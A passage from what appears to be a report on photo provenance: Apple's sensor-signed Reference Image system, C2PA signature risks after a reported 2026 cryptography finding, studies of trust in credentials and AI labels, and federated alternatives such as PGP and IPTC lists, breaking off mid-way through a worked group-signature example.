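Apple announced its system two weeks after the first Pixel forgeries appeared. According to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026), the feature is opt-in and available on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) then published a technical description. Sam Gregory, who works at WITNESS and helped model the harms of C2PA, adds details in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), some of them from a briefing Apple gave him before the launch.

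Together they describe this process:

1. In the factory, each camera sensor creates its own pair of keys. The secret key never leaves the sensor, and Apple certifies the public one.
2. When the photographer chooses Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state in which its own software cannot alter the picture.
3. She takes a photograph, and the sensor signs the raw pixel data before it reaches the rest of the phone. A security chip signs details that come from elsewhere, such as the focal length.
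4. The phone adds proof of when she took the picture. The result is a "digital negative", which stays on the phone.
5. If she chooses to develop the negative, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, a group of Apple servers designed so that nobody, including Apple, can see the data they process. The servers check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and the phone belong together.
6. The servers do the minimum processing needed to make the picture viewable, and Apple signs it.

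The photographer now has an ordinary photograph, which she can edit, and a reference image, which shows what the sensor recorded. A bystander she erases from the photograph still appears in the reference image. The phone deletes the negative 30 days after development unless she decides to keep it.

Signing at the sensor addresses the weakness that the Pixel forgeries exposed. An attacker who takes over an iPhone's operating system can still tamper with the data, but cannot make the sensor sign a picture it did not capture without also finding a flaw in the sensor.

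The two time limits come from Apple's time-stamping service. The phone requests a signed token about every 15 minutes and keeps the latest one. Nobody could have had that token before Apple issued it, so a signature that covers it must have been made later. After the photograph, the phone requests a second token, which shows that the picture existed by then. If the tokens date from 14:00 and 14:12, she took the photograph between those times. If she was offline all day, they might date from 08:00 and 19:00, which only narrows the time to an 11-hour range.

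An ordinary C2PA time-stamp establishes only the latest time a photograph could have been taken. Establishing the earliest time as well makes it harder to pass off a photograph of last year's march as one from this morning.

Apple also uses an AI model to score the raw data for the physical characteristics its sensors should produce. Gregory explains that Apple keeps the model's workings private and maintains a running score for each camera. If a camera's pictures drift too far from what Apple expects, the company can revoke all of them. According to the passages quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026), it can also revoke a single photograph.

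Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, with no public credential for the photographer or her phone. A viewer therefore cannot use the signature to identify her or find her other pictures, and Apple can revoke an image without naming her.

### Apple's argument and Gregory's assessment

Apple argues that C2PA adds provenance too late, after the camera's software has processed the picture. An attacker can then interfere at any point in the editing chain, and a viewer cannot detect it. The Pixel forgeries support this criticism.

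Apple also says that C2PA systems can endanger photographers by tying a picture to a person or a device. This objection is fair for some cameras, such as Nikon's, which received their certificates through registered accounts, but much less so for the Pixel, which uses each key only once.

Apple presents its control over the whole chain as an advantage, because it designs the sensor, the phone and the servers to work together. Before the launch, Buchanan, one of the harshest critics of camera signing, wrote that this integration would probably give Apple a significant advantage, and that attackers might turn to photographing screens instead.

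Gregory calls the design the most reliable approach yet for ensuring that a photograph shows reality. He credits Apple with separating trust in a picture from the photographer's identity and with planning for failure. The system does not need the photographer's location, and pictures can be taken offline. He defends keeping the fraud model secret, since publishing it would help attackers, but stresses that its scores are probabilities, unlike the yes-or-no result of a signature check.

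His assessment carries weight because he has worked on the problem for about fifteen years. He and his colleagues began building their own tools for trustworthy capture after people dismissed real footage from Syria as fake. They argued that every camera should have a similar mode and raised the idea with Apple around 2016. Apple now offers one on the main camera of two expensive phones, which leaves out most of the people who film abuses.

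Gregory also asks whether the fraud model checks for photographs of screens, which Apple's technical description does not specify. Independent capture apps have done so for some time. He adds that Apple has only promised that people will be able to compare the two versions of a picture in other companies' viewers.

### The developers' objections

Software developers also objected online that a camera can photograph a screen, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). If someone displays an AI-made image on a good monitor and photographs it, the sensor will sign an accurate record of the light that reached it. Apple's guarantee that a real camera took the picture would be true, but viewers would still be deceived. A depth sensor can help detect a flat screen, but a determined forger will look for ways around that too.

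Developers also objected that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. The signature on a finished image reveals nothing about her, but the negative she uploads carries the signature of her particular sensor. Apple says its servers keep the sensor's signature private, and outside experts can inspect the software they run. Inspection is stronger protection than a written promise, but experts can miss flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher received $150,000 for finding a vulnerability in Private Cloud Compute. That flaw did not necessarily put reference images at risk, but it shows why relying on one operator is uncomfortable.

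Another objection concerned identity checks, such as a bank's request for a reference image of a customer's passport. The image could show that a camera had photographed something that looked like a passport, but the bank would still need to check that the passport was genuine.

### What Apple alone decides

A camera maker in the C2PA system can choose among several certificate authorities, but an iPhone photographer has to rely on Apple. Apple decides which phones have the feature, which negatives pass its tests and which finished images to revoke. If a government blocks Apple's servers, the photographer can keep the negative but cannot turn it into a reference image until she can reach the servers.

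Apple's shared signature makes it harder to single out one photographer than Nikon's registered accounts did. But a government that wanted to discredit a picture of a beating could press Apple to revoke that image without knowing who took it. Apple has strong commercial reasons to refuse, since a single political revocation could ruin the feature's reputation. If it gave in, though, viewers would struggle to tell the revocation from a response to fraud, because the fraud model is secret.

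The same secrecy would hamper an honest photographer whose sensor was faulty. She could lose every reference image she had made, and Apple could not fully explain its decision without helping forgers. If Apple revoked all her images at once, an observer who noticed which ones failed together might also learn that they came from one phone. Apple says it can revoke images without exposing a photographer's identity, but someone who already knew that she had taken one of them could infer that she had taken the rest.

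Google and Apple have handled the conflict between anonymity and revocation differently. Google has made it difficult for anyone, probably including itself, to link pictures taken by the same phone. Apple has kept the ability to revoke all of a phone's pictures together, which helps it respond when a phone is compromised but also gives it more power over phones that have not been compromised.

### Checking an image without Apple

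Apple (2026) said in its launch announcement that other developers could build support for reference images into their apps on iOS, iPadOS and macOS. A newspaper could therefore check the images in its own software, but it would still rely on Apple's operating systems. An independent program is possible in principle, because checking the signature itself requires only the file and Apple's public key. But the program would also need the format's details and an up-to-date source of revocations, which only Apple can supply.

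Apple has kept the system separate from C2PA. In August, PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* had warned, based on code in a test version, that Apple might create a separate silo. Canon, Leica, Nikon, Sony and Google had all adopted Content Credentials. A picture desk that receives photographs from iPhones and from these companies' devices now needs two kinds of check, and a reader may assume that a picture that passed one has passed both.

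The separation gives photographers and readers an alternative to C2PA's list, but only if they use the right phone. A photographer whose camera C2PA has rejected cannot ask Apple to sign her pictures.

California's rules for platforms favour specifications from a standards body, and a format that one company controls may not qualify. The state's law will also require new phones to record provenance by default, but reference mode is off until the photographer turns it on. Apple will probably need another form of provenance for ordinary iPhone pictures, and C2PA's standard is the obvious candidate.

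### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Google's and Apple's systems assume that nobody can work out a secret key from the matching public key. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

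Governments already knew of the findings. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their own switch, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The British agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. By 3 December Apple and seven other technology companies supported the American push, according to *Apple Backs U.S. Push for Quantum-Resistant Encryption* (Levytam, 2026).

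The consequences for signed photographs depend on which algorithms have the weaknesses. Version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, from 2025, permits RSA signatures and two elliptic-curve types, ECDSA and Ed25519. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA with 2,048-bit keys, the smallest that C2PA accepts. The joint statement leaves open whether elliptic-curve signatures are safe. None of the three algorithms is post-quantum, so pictures signed with them would be vulnerable to a powerful enough quantum computer in any case.

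Gregory writes that Apple built the signature on its reference images to stay secure for decades. He doesn't name the algorithm, but Apple could hardly make that promise without a post-quantum one. Apple has used post-quantum encryption in iMessage and some other services for years, according to AppleInsider's *Where and how Apple has already implemented post quantum encryption* (2026), but signing a picture requires a different algorithm from encrypting a message.

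### Protecting old signatures

If someone found a practical way to compute the secret keys for one of C2PA's signing algorithms, moving cameras to a new algorithm would protect only new pictures. A forger could still sign as any camera that had used the old one, and could also forge the date if the time-stamping service had used the same algorithm. A genuine photograph from 2025 would then look no different from a fake made in 2030, and C2PA's rule of accepting old signatures that have a trusted time-stamp would no longer help.

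The remedy is to time-stamp old pictures again before anyone can forge their signatures. An archive hashes each file together with its provenance record and old time-stamp, then obtains a new time-stamp signed with a post-quantum algorithm. Years later, a reader can verify that the old signature existed when only the key's owner could have made it. This works only if the hash function is still secure, and the joint statement does not specify which kinds of algorithm the weaknesses affect.

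A large archive can do this efficiently with the same kind of hash tree that Certificate Transparency uses, because it needs only one new time-stamp, for the root, and a short proof for each photograph. Post-quantum signatures are larger than current ones but still small compared with a photograph. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, one of the US standards, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, and a photograph often takes several million.

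Getting everyone to act in time would be harder. A news agency can assign staff to add new time-stamps, but a bystander who filmed a beating in 2025 may not know that her video needs one. The deadline is also uncertain, because a government that found a way to forge signatures would have good reason to keep it secret. Copies already in circulation would lack the new time-stamp, so a checking program would need somewhere to look it up.

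Some cameras may lack the hardware for a new signing algorithm. If Apple's sensors sign with an older one, Apple may be unable to change it in phones already sold. Existing reference images would keep their value as long as Apple's own signature remained secure, but new negatives from those phones would prove little.

C2PA would have to decide when verification software should stop accepting the old algorithms and whose new time-stamps could keep old pictures valid. An early cutoff would discredit genuine photographs whose owners had not yet obtained new time-stamps, while a late one would give forgers more time to pass off new fakes as old pictures.

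## How readers and platforms treat content without credentials

Provenance authorities can influence what people believe only if readers or platforms treat marked and unmarked pictures differently. In experiments, readers do treat them differently, but the differences are mostly small. Large platforms label content inconsistently and remove most signed records from the files people upload.

### Trust in pictures with credentials

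In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues tested Content Credentials on 6,114 people in the US, Britain and Norway in late 2024. Each participant saw previews of six news articles, half from a widely trusted outlet such as the BBC and half from a less trusted one such as The Sun. Below the pictures, the researchers showed either nothing, a Content Credentials logo, basic details such as the date and place, or a full record that also described edits and checks.

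Participants then rated their trust in the outlet on a seven-point scale. The logo alone raised trust by 0.13 points, the basic details by 0.29 and the full record by 0.50. Widely trusted outlets scored about one point higher than the others, so a full record raised trust by roughly half that difference. Less trusted outlets gained slightly more from credentials, so they would also lose slightly more if an authority refused to issue them.

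Participants could not check the records. The researchers made up details where real ones were missing and used placeholder text for the edits. People were therefore responding to the sight of a detailed record. The articles were mostly about finance, and the label was prominent, so the effect might be weaker in a busy feed or on a divisive subject.

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, 2023) describes an experiment in which 595 social media users in the US and Britain rated the same posts twice, first without provenance records and then with them. Some records were complete, while others were marked "incomplete", as might happen after an edit in a tool that did not support the standard, or "invalid", meaning that someone had tampered with them. People trusted a post less if its record was incomplete, and less still if it was invalid,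 sometimes even when the picture was honest.

Trust also tended to fall in Feng's experiment when people saw any record, probably because many of the posts were deceptive or heavily edited. A picture with a broken record may therefore fare worse than one that never had a record. If an authority revoked a newspaper's certificate and apps displayed the failure, readers might trust that newspaper less than one that had never signed its pictures.

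### The effect on unmarked pictures

Most research on unmarked pictures concerns AI labels, which warn that a picture is artificial. In April 2025, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU (*That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 2025). Half the posts had AI-made images, the other half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a true claim. One group saw no labels, another saw every AI image labelled, and a third saw some labels in the wrong places.

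The labels helped people reject false claims illustrated with AI images. People judged 84.9 percent of these posts correctly with a label and 82.1 percent without one. But people who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims beside human-made photographs, and less likely to believe true claims beside AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have used the labels to judge the claims, although the labels described only the images.

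Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, measured the spillover more directly. They showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts, six of them with AI-made or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events had really happened. In two of the three groups, half the AI images carried a label. On a 0-to-100 scale, a label reduced belief in the event by about 9 points (0.27 standard deviations). Seeing labels on other pictures raised belief in events shown in unlabelled ones by about 2 points (0.057 standard deviations). The increase was clearest for genuine photographs.

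Two larger experiments with 11,044 participants in total, reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, also found that labelling some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no net effect, because labels led people to assume that the remaining pictures were genuine but also made them more suspicious in general. The benefit to unlabelled pictures is therefore small at best.

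If readers got used to seeing a credential on real photographs, they might start to doubt photographs without one. The evidence for this is indirect. Pawelczyk and his colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which warnings on some news headlines made the unmarked ones more believable. When the researchers also marked some headlines "Verified", the unmarked ones lost that extra credibility. The experiment tested headlines rather than photographs, and losing extra credibility is less serious than becoming suspect, but the result points in the direction that small publishers fear.

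Labels can change what people believe about a message's origin without changing how much it persuades them. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested political messages on 1,601 Americans. According to *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026), most participants believed the labels, yet the messages still shifted their views by almost 10 points. Credentials probably matter more for evidence than for opinion, because an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it, while the value of a photograph offered as proof of a beating depends much more on where it came from.

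### What platforms do with the marks

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted AI-made images and videos on five large platforms, which labelled only 169 of the 516 posts. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*). That September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 files with ten AI tools and uploaded them to four platforms (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, although 15 of the 17 files carried standard signals that AI had made them.

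| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's March 2026 test | Labelled in Rijsbosch and colleagues' September 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 |

Labelling has probably improved, but the two tests used different AI tools and the second was small. In March, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, but in September it missed the one OpenAI video in the test.

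When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their files again, most of the original provenance signals were gone. The main exceptions were signals that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could detect. Anyone who receives such a file second-hand therefore has to rely on those companies' detectors. TikTok consistently added a new signed record to the files it had labelled, and YouTube did so for some.

The researchers also examined 500 public posts by hand. Platforms had labelled only a third of the sample's deepfakes on sensitive subjects such as war and elections, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Some labels on Instagram and YouTube appear only when a viewer opens the post's description.

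These audits used AI-made files, so they do not show how often a signed camera photograph keeps its record. YouTube does display such records, using the "captured with a camera" notice that Buchanan's forged video received, and LinkedIn shows Content Credentials when they are available.

Platforms may also use credentials in ways the public cannot see. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes keep it for internal purposes. A platform could use the data to decide which posts to promote, and an auditor who checked only for labels would not detect this. People in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups suspected that platforms would apply labels selectively.

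### Institutions that rely on credentials

The clearest institutional use of credentials so far is automatic labelling. TikTok and YouTube say they use C2PA metadata to identify AI-made content. Posts identified as AI-made can also lose their audience. Between January 2025 and September 2026, about 9 percent of the moderation decisions that Instagram reported to an EU database concerned synthetic media, and Instagram removed or demoted the content in nearly all of those cases. The database does not show how many of these decisions began with a credential.

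*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) reports that Google Search can show information about an image's AI origin, but that is different from using the information to rank results. None of the audits tested whether platforms promote camera-signed pictures over unsigned ones.

Newsrooms have started to ask more of their suppliers. 小寺 (2026) reports in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, from a broadcasting summit in Tokyo, that stations are receiving more signed photographs but most specialised news-editing software cannot handle their provenance records. The recommended steps include requiring C2PA support when buying equipment and measuring how many credentials survive editing. Freelancers would be affected if newsrooms extended this requirement to the pictures they buy, and an editor who had spent heavily on a fully signed workflow would have some reason to do so.

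Courts have long had ways to authenticate photographs without content credentials. In US federal courts, for example, a witness can testify that a picture shows what she saw. A bystander who has to stay anonymous cannot do this.

Insurers have a stronger incentive to require provenance, since they pay claims based on customers' pictures. Truepic, one of C2PA's founders, sells them tools for taking verified photographs of damage. An insurer that accepted only those photographs would in effect make provenance a condition of payment. It is unclear whether any court or insurer has rejected a picture solely because it lacked Content Credentials.

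### The liar's dividend

As fakes become more convincing, liars can more easily dismiss real footage as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) argues that societies may come to believe convincing fabrications or to believe nothing, and that either outcome benefits people who want to avoid accountability.

There is some evidence that readers already doubt real pictures. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a genuine news-agency photograph or a similar AI-made image. Many thought the genuine photograph was AI-made. Believing an image was AI-made reduced demand for the outlet's newsletter and people's opinion of its quality by about 10 percentage points, even when the image was real. Labels did little to correct these mistakes.

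Some human rights groups want credentials despite the risk of surveillance and exclusion, because officials can dismiss real footage as fake. Suppose a bystander films soldiers beating a prisoner, and the defence minister says the video is AI-made. He may not have to prove it if he can raise enough doubt to delay an investigation. A signed record from the camera would give investigators a specific reason to reject his claim. Gregory and his colleagues built their capture tools in response to the same problem in Syria.

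Credentials could make it easier to deny real videos. Once many cameras sign their pictures, a minister filmed by a bystander can say that a real video would have had a signature. Bystanders with old phones that can't sign videos would then be worse off than before, although those with signing phones would be better protected.

In WITNESS's *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025), Castellanos insists that people should not automatically discredit content without verifiable provenance, and expects that a significant share of online content will always lack a traceable origin. Judges and editors can follow this advice, but a minister who wants to dismiss such content has no reason to.

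### Two predictions

One prediction is that content will need credentials to be believed. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains how this could happen. To deter people from deleting the signed records that identify AI images, a checking program would have to treat a missing record as suspicious, so genuine pictures would need records too. People with old phones, open-source tools or reasons to stay anonymous would lose credibility, much as C2PA itself warned in 2021.

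The opposite prediction is that coverage will remain so patchy that a missing credential means nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA record as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent". An authority that refused a photographer a certificate would then do her little harm, because almost everyone else's pictures would lack credentials too.

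Current evidence favours the second prediction on social media. Platforms lose too many records for readers to draw conclusions from a missing one, and in the experiments unlabelled pictures gained a little trust or none. The prediction is weaker for news sites, which control their own pages and can display a full record. A news outlet without credentials would not gain the extra trust that Trattner and colleagues measured.

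As more genuine pictures carry credentials, a reader has more reason to doubt a picture without one. Suppose she thinks that 80 percent of pictures of a certain kind are genuine, or odds of 4 to 1, and that fakes never carry a valid camera credential. Let *c* be the share of genuine pictures that reach her with a visible credential. When a picture arrives without one, the odds that it is genuine fall to 4 × (1 − *c*) to 1.

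If *c* is 10 percent, she should still think the unmarked picture is 78 percent likely to be genuine. The likelihood falls to 67 percent at 50 percent coverage, to an even chance at 75 percent, and to 29 percent at 90 percent, where she would be right to doubt most unmarked pictures. Forged credentials like Buchanan's would make the drop smaller, because some fakes would then be marked.

Coverage depends on platforms as well as cameras. If cameras signed 90 percent of genuine pictures but platforms displayed only 60 percent of those credentials, *c* would be 54 percent, and an unmarked picture would still be 65 percent likely to be genuine. If platforms displayed 95 percent of the credentials, that likelihood would fall to 37 percent, even if cameras signed no more pictures than before. California's requirements, which apply to platforms from 2027 and device makers from 2028, should raise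 both shares.

Exclusion could also begin in one field long before most pictures carry credentials. If nearly all news-agency photographs arrived signed, a picture editor could reasonably question an unsigned one from an agency. She would be wrong to apply the same standard to a bystander's video, since few bystanders have cameras that sign their files, but she might do so under deadline pressure.

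Changing what apps display would be the fastest way to reverse the present situation. Most apps currently show nothing beside an unsigned picture. If a large platform started labeling these pictures "origin unknown", Feng's results for incomplete records suggest that trust in them would fall, even if few genuine pictures carried credentials. Although the platform would make that choice, the label would greatly increase C2PA's power, because a photographer whose app C2PA had rejected would have a warning beside everything she published.

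## Federated and decentralized alternatives, 1991 to 2026

If C2PA rejected a photographer's app, she would lose less if readers trusted someone else to vouch for her pictures. Programmers, human-rights groups and news organisations have built several systems that could provide this alternative. Some have no body that keeps a trust list, while others let several bodies keep lists. Most work technically, but control has often returned to whoever runs the most convenient app or server.

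### The PGP web of trust

In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting and signing messages. The 1992 version let users confirm whose key was whose without a certificate authority. If Alice meets Bob and checks his identity and his key, she signs the key. Carol, who has never met Bob, can then accept his key if she trusts Alice to check carefully.

Carol decides how far to trust each person. By default, GnuPG, a widely used free program of the same type, accepts a key signed by one person she trusts fully or three she trusts partly. The chain of signatures can be up to five steps long. Two users can reach different conclusions about the same key, and nobody can withdraw Bob's key for everyone else.

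Few people managed to use PGP. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted email with it. Only a third succeeded, and a quarter accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted. The web of trust took even more effort, because people had to meet in person and judge how careful their friends were. Each published signature also revealed that two people probably knew each other, which could endanger a dissident. A reader who sees a picture from a city where she knows nobody may also have no chain of acquaintances linking her to the photographer.

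Volunteers ran the servers that distributed PGP keys and designed them never to delete anything, so that no government could force them to remove a key. In June 2019 somebody exploited this by attaching tens of thousands of junk signatures to the keys of two well-known developers, which made the keys unusable in GnuPG. GnuPG's developers then made the program ignore other people's signatures on downloaded keys by default. Thunderbird and other popular programs use a newer server, keys.openpgp.org, which confirms email addresses itself and leaves out most of those signatures. For most users, the default setting and the central server replaced the web of trust, in which people vouched for each other's keys by signing them.

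The web of trust is still used in communities whose members meet in person. Debian, which produces a free operating system, asks new developers to have their keys signed by existing developers. But a small team maintains Debian's official collection of keys and so controls whose software Debian accepts.

### Linked time-stamps and blockchains

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) addresses the narrower problem of stopping a time-stamping service from issuing false dates. In its main solution, the service receives a document's hash and puts it in a certificate together with the hash of the previous certificate. To backdate a document, the service would have to insert a new certificate between two that customers already hold, and the hashes would no longer match.

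Their other solution had no central service. The document's hash would select several users at random, and each would sign the date, so a forger could not choose whom to bribe. But this needed many users to be available and willing to sign, and it was the linked version that became a business, Surety. In 1995 the company began publishing a summary hash in the classified section of the *New York Times*. It could not then have rewritten its records unnoticed without changing every library's copy of the newspaper.

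Bitcoin's 2008 design cites Haber and Stornetta and links blocks of transactions in a similar way. Thousands of computers hold copies of the resulting blockchain. OpenTimestamps, a free service that the programmer Peter Todd launched in 2016, joins many people's hashes in a hash tree and records only the root on Bitcoin's blockchain. A user who keeps her short proof can check it against any copy of the blockchain, even if OpenTimestamps has closed.

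These records prove that a file existed by a certain time, but not who made it or how. Someone can register an AI-made picture as easily as a photograph, or register another person's photograph before the photographer does. An early timestamp is still useful against some lies. If a bystander registers a video within an hour of an attack, nobody can plausibly claim that she made it a month later.

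Bitcoin mining has become concentrated, and in 2025 two groups of miners often produced about half of the new blocks. They could delay a new time-stamp, but another miner could include it, and rewriting old ones would take an enormous amount of computing. A more practical weakness is that a full copy of the blockchain takes up hundreds of gigabytes, so most people look up a record on someone else's website and trust the answer.

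### Capture tools for human-rights work

The Guardian Project and WITNESS released ProofMode in 2017. The app hashes each photograph, records details such as the time and location, and signs them with a PGP key that it creates on the phone. It can also send the hash to OpenTimestamps. A witness can post the picture alone and give the signed details privately to an investigator.

Nobody has to approve a ProofMode user's key, so an investigator needs another way to find out whose key it is and whether the phone has been tampered with. The app can have Google or Apple vouch for the phone, but this gives those companies some control again.

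Starling Lab, based at Stanford and the University of Southern California, was the third partner in Reuters and Canon's camera test in Ukraine. In 2022, it and the company Hala Systems sent the International Criminal Court's prosecutor a file on attacks on schools in Kharkiv. They had saved social media posts, registered their hashes on several blockchains and stored copies on a decentralized network. The evidence would survive if a platform deleted the posts. A prosecutor could confirm that nobody had changed the copies since the lab registered them, but would still have to trust the lab to have collected them accurately.

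A more centralized tool has a clearer record in court. The International Bar Association launched eyeWitness to Atrocities in 2015. Its app sends pictures to a secure store, and the organization can explain to a court how the pictures have been kept. In 2018 a military court in the Democratic Republic of Congo convicted two militia commanders in a case that used photographs from the app. Judges are used to questioning a custodian about evidence, so they may find a responsible organization more useful than a blockchain.

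### The IPTC's list of news publishers

The IPTC's list adds a second authority to the C2PA system. The IPTC launched the list in September 2024 so that news organisations could sign content in their own names (IPTC, 2024). The IPTC confirms who the publisher is, and a certificate authority issues the certificate. Early participants included the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and Agence France-Presse, and the IPTC later added France Télévisions, the Norwegian agency NTB and Ireland's RTÉ.

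This division limits what either body can do alone. Under IPTC rules from November 2026, a publisher can choose among five certificate authorities. If the IPTC withdraws its approval, it asks the authority to revoke the certificate. If the authority refuses, the IPTC can remove the certificate from the list. Expired certificates stay on the list so readers can check old pictures. A publisher normally gets 30 days to fix a problem, but the IPTC can act immediately when safety is at stake.

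Admission favours established organisations. IPTC (2024) stated in its policy on credentials that applications were not generally open. It would give priority to publishers whose identity was easy to prove, and acknowledged that this might be easier for its own members. It would also consider whether the list already served a publisher's market. By July 2026 any news publisher could fill in a form, but the IPTC still decided whom to admit. The IPTC judges identity, not editorial quality, so it has little reason to reject a publisher for its opinions. But established members of the trade are deciding whether to admit newcomers, as they did in the Stationers' Company.

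When C2PA restricted the main signature to hardware and software, the IPTC had to move publishers' names to an optional second signature. By July 2026, few tools supported the change, and the IPTC knew of only one commercial product with built-in support for its recommended method (IPTC, 2026).

The IPTC hopes that "the absence of C2PA metadata will be signal enough" to suggest that content may be untrustworthy. If readers came to think that way, its list would matter much more to the small publishers it has not admitted.

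### A separate signature for people

The second signature follows a standard from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which began in 2024 and later joined the Decentralized Identity Foundation. This signature covers who takes responsibility for a picture, while the tool's signature covers how it was made. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* specifies that one person or organisation signs each identity statement.

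The separation means that C2PA does not have to decide who counts as a journalist. However, CAWG requires every compliant checking program to support certain lists, including the IPTC's, which gives the IPTC a reach that other independent list keepers lack.

An individual photographer has two main options. She can buy a certificate, which SSL.com's page *CAWG Certificates* lists at $49 a year. Or she can use an identity aggregator, a company that confirms she controls, for example, an Instagram account and a website. Instagram cannot sign her photograph, so the aggregator signs a statement about her accounts on her behalf. Adobe runs such a service. It is convenient, but she depends on a company that could stop signing for her.

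Readers' software also has to accept the aggregator. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* explains that the initiative's widely available code library treats an aggregator as untrusted unless the developer has listed it. This precaution makes sense because anyone can create an identifier and claim to be an aggregator. But if most developers copy the same short list, whoever maintains it will decide which identity services are useful.

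CAWG may reduce this dependence. In November 2025 Perry and Scouten described a proposal to create a separate key pair for every picture, so that a photographer who had fled her country could later prove she took one picture without linking herself to the rest. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Progress Report from the Creator Assertions WG* says the group also had to choose which types of decentralized identifier to recommend or require. That choice will affect which identity providers work everywhere.

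Creators also face pressure to attach their names to their work routinely. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* (2026) reported that representatives of music, entertainment, advertising and news presented a draft statement at an IPTC meeting in April 2026 that every tool for creative work should support CAWG as well as C2PA. Musicians and agencies want credit for their work, but if names become routine, a photographer who withholds hers could face the same suspicion as one without credentials.

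### Lists that anyone could publish

Other groups could keep lists too, and Christian Paquin of Microsoft has drafted a simple format for them. A journalists' union, for example, would publish a file with its contact details and either its members' certificates or links to where they publish their keys. With links, a member could replace a key without waiting for the union to update the list. Whoever runs the checking program would choose which lists to trust.

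Health care provides a successful precedent. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an industry group kept a public list of more than 600 organisations that issued digital vaccination records, and automated scripts checked their keys every day. Verifiers had a strong reason to use the list because they needed to read the records. There is not yet comparable demand for a union's list of photographers.

Paquin's *Trust List Information* also suggests including a link to an outside trust list in a picture's provenance record. A program that did not recognise the signer could then tell the reader where to find out more. But a forger could link to his own list, so someone would still have to decide which lists to trust.

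The W3C's draft *Verifiable Credentials for Recognition v0.9* (2026) takes a related approach. A recognised body would sign a statement that another organisation may issue certain credentials, and a photographer could show this statement alongside her own credential. This approach could work with existing certificate lists as well as new decentralized systems.

These formats make it easy to start a list, but they don't make it easy to persuade app makers to include it. The IPTC's demonstration page has examples that pass when checked against one list and fail against another. Browser makers became powerful rival list keepers because each put its list in a program that millions of people already used, and a union has no such program.

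### How to sign without revealing who you are

A news agency may want to show that one of its photographers took a picture of a massacre. It may also want to be unable to tell which one, so that no government can force it to name her. Paquin's *Privacy for C2PA signers* compares four ways to hide a signer's identity.

| Method | Can readers link two of her pictures? | Can the issuer trace her? | Does C2PA's current standard support it? |
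|---|---|---|---|
| One self-made certificate | Yes | There is no issuer | Yes |
| A new certificate for each picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| A BBS credential, which reveals only chosen details | No | No | No |
| A zero-knowledge proof about an ordinary certificate | No | No | Partly |

Only the last two would suit the agency. Both use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The following small example, based on a method cryptographers published in 1994, shows how a group member can sign without revealing which member she is.

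Amina and Ben are the agency's only photographers. In all the multiplication below, they keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Each has a secret number *x* and publishes *y* = 2ˣ. Amina's secret is 3, so she publishes 8. Ben's is 7, so he publishes 13.

To prove that she knew her secret, Amina could choose a random number *r* and publish *t* = 2ʳ. A reader would send her an unpredictable challenge *c*, and she would answer with *s* = *r* + *cx*. The reader would check that 2ˢ equals *t* × *y*ᶜ. The random number keeps the answer from revealing her secret. Someone who knew the challenge in advance could cheat by choosing *s* first and working backwards to a *t* that fits. Amina uses this trick to fill in Ben's part:

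1. For Ben, she chooses the challenge 4 and the answer 5, then works backwards to get *t* = 12.
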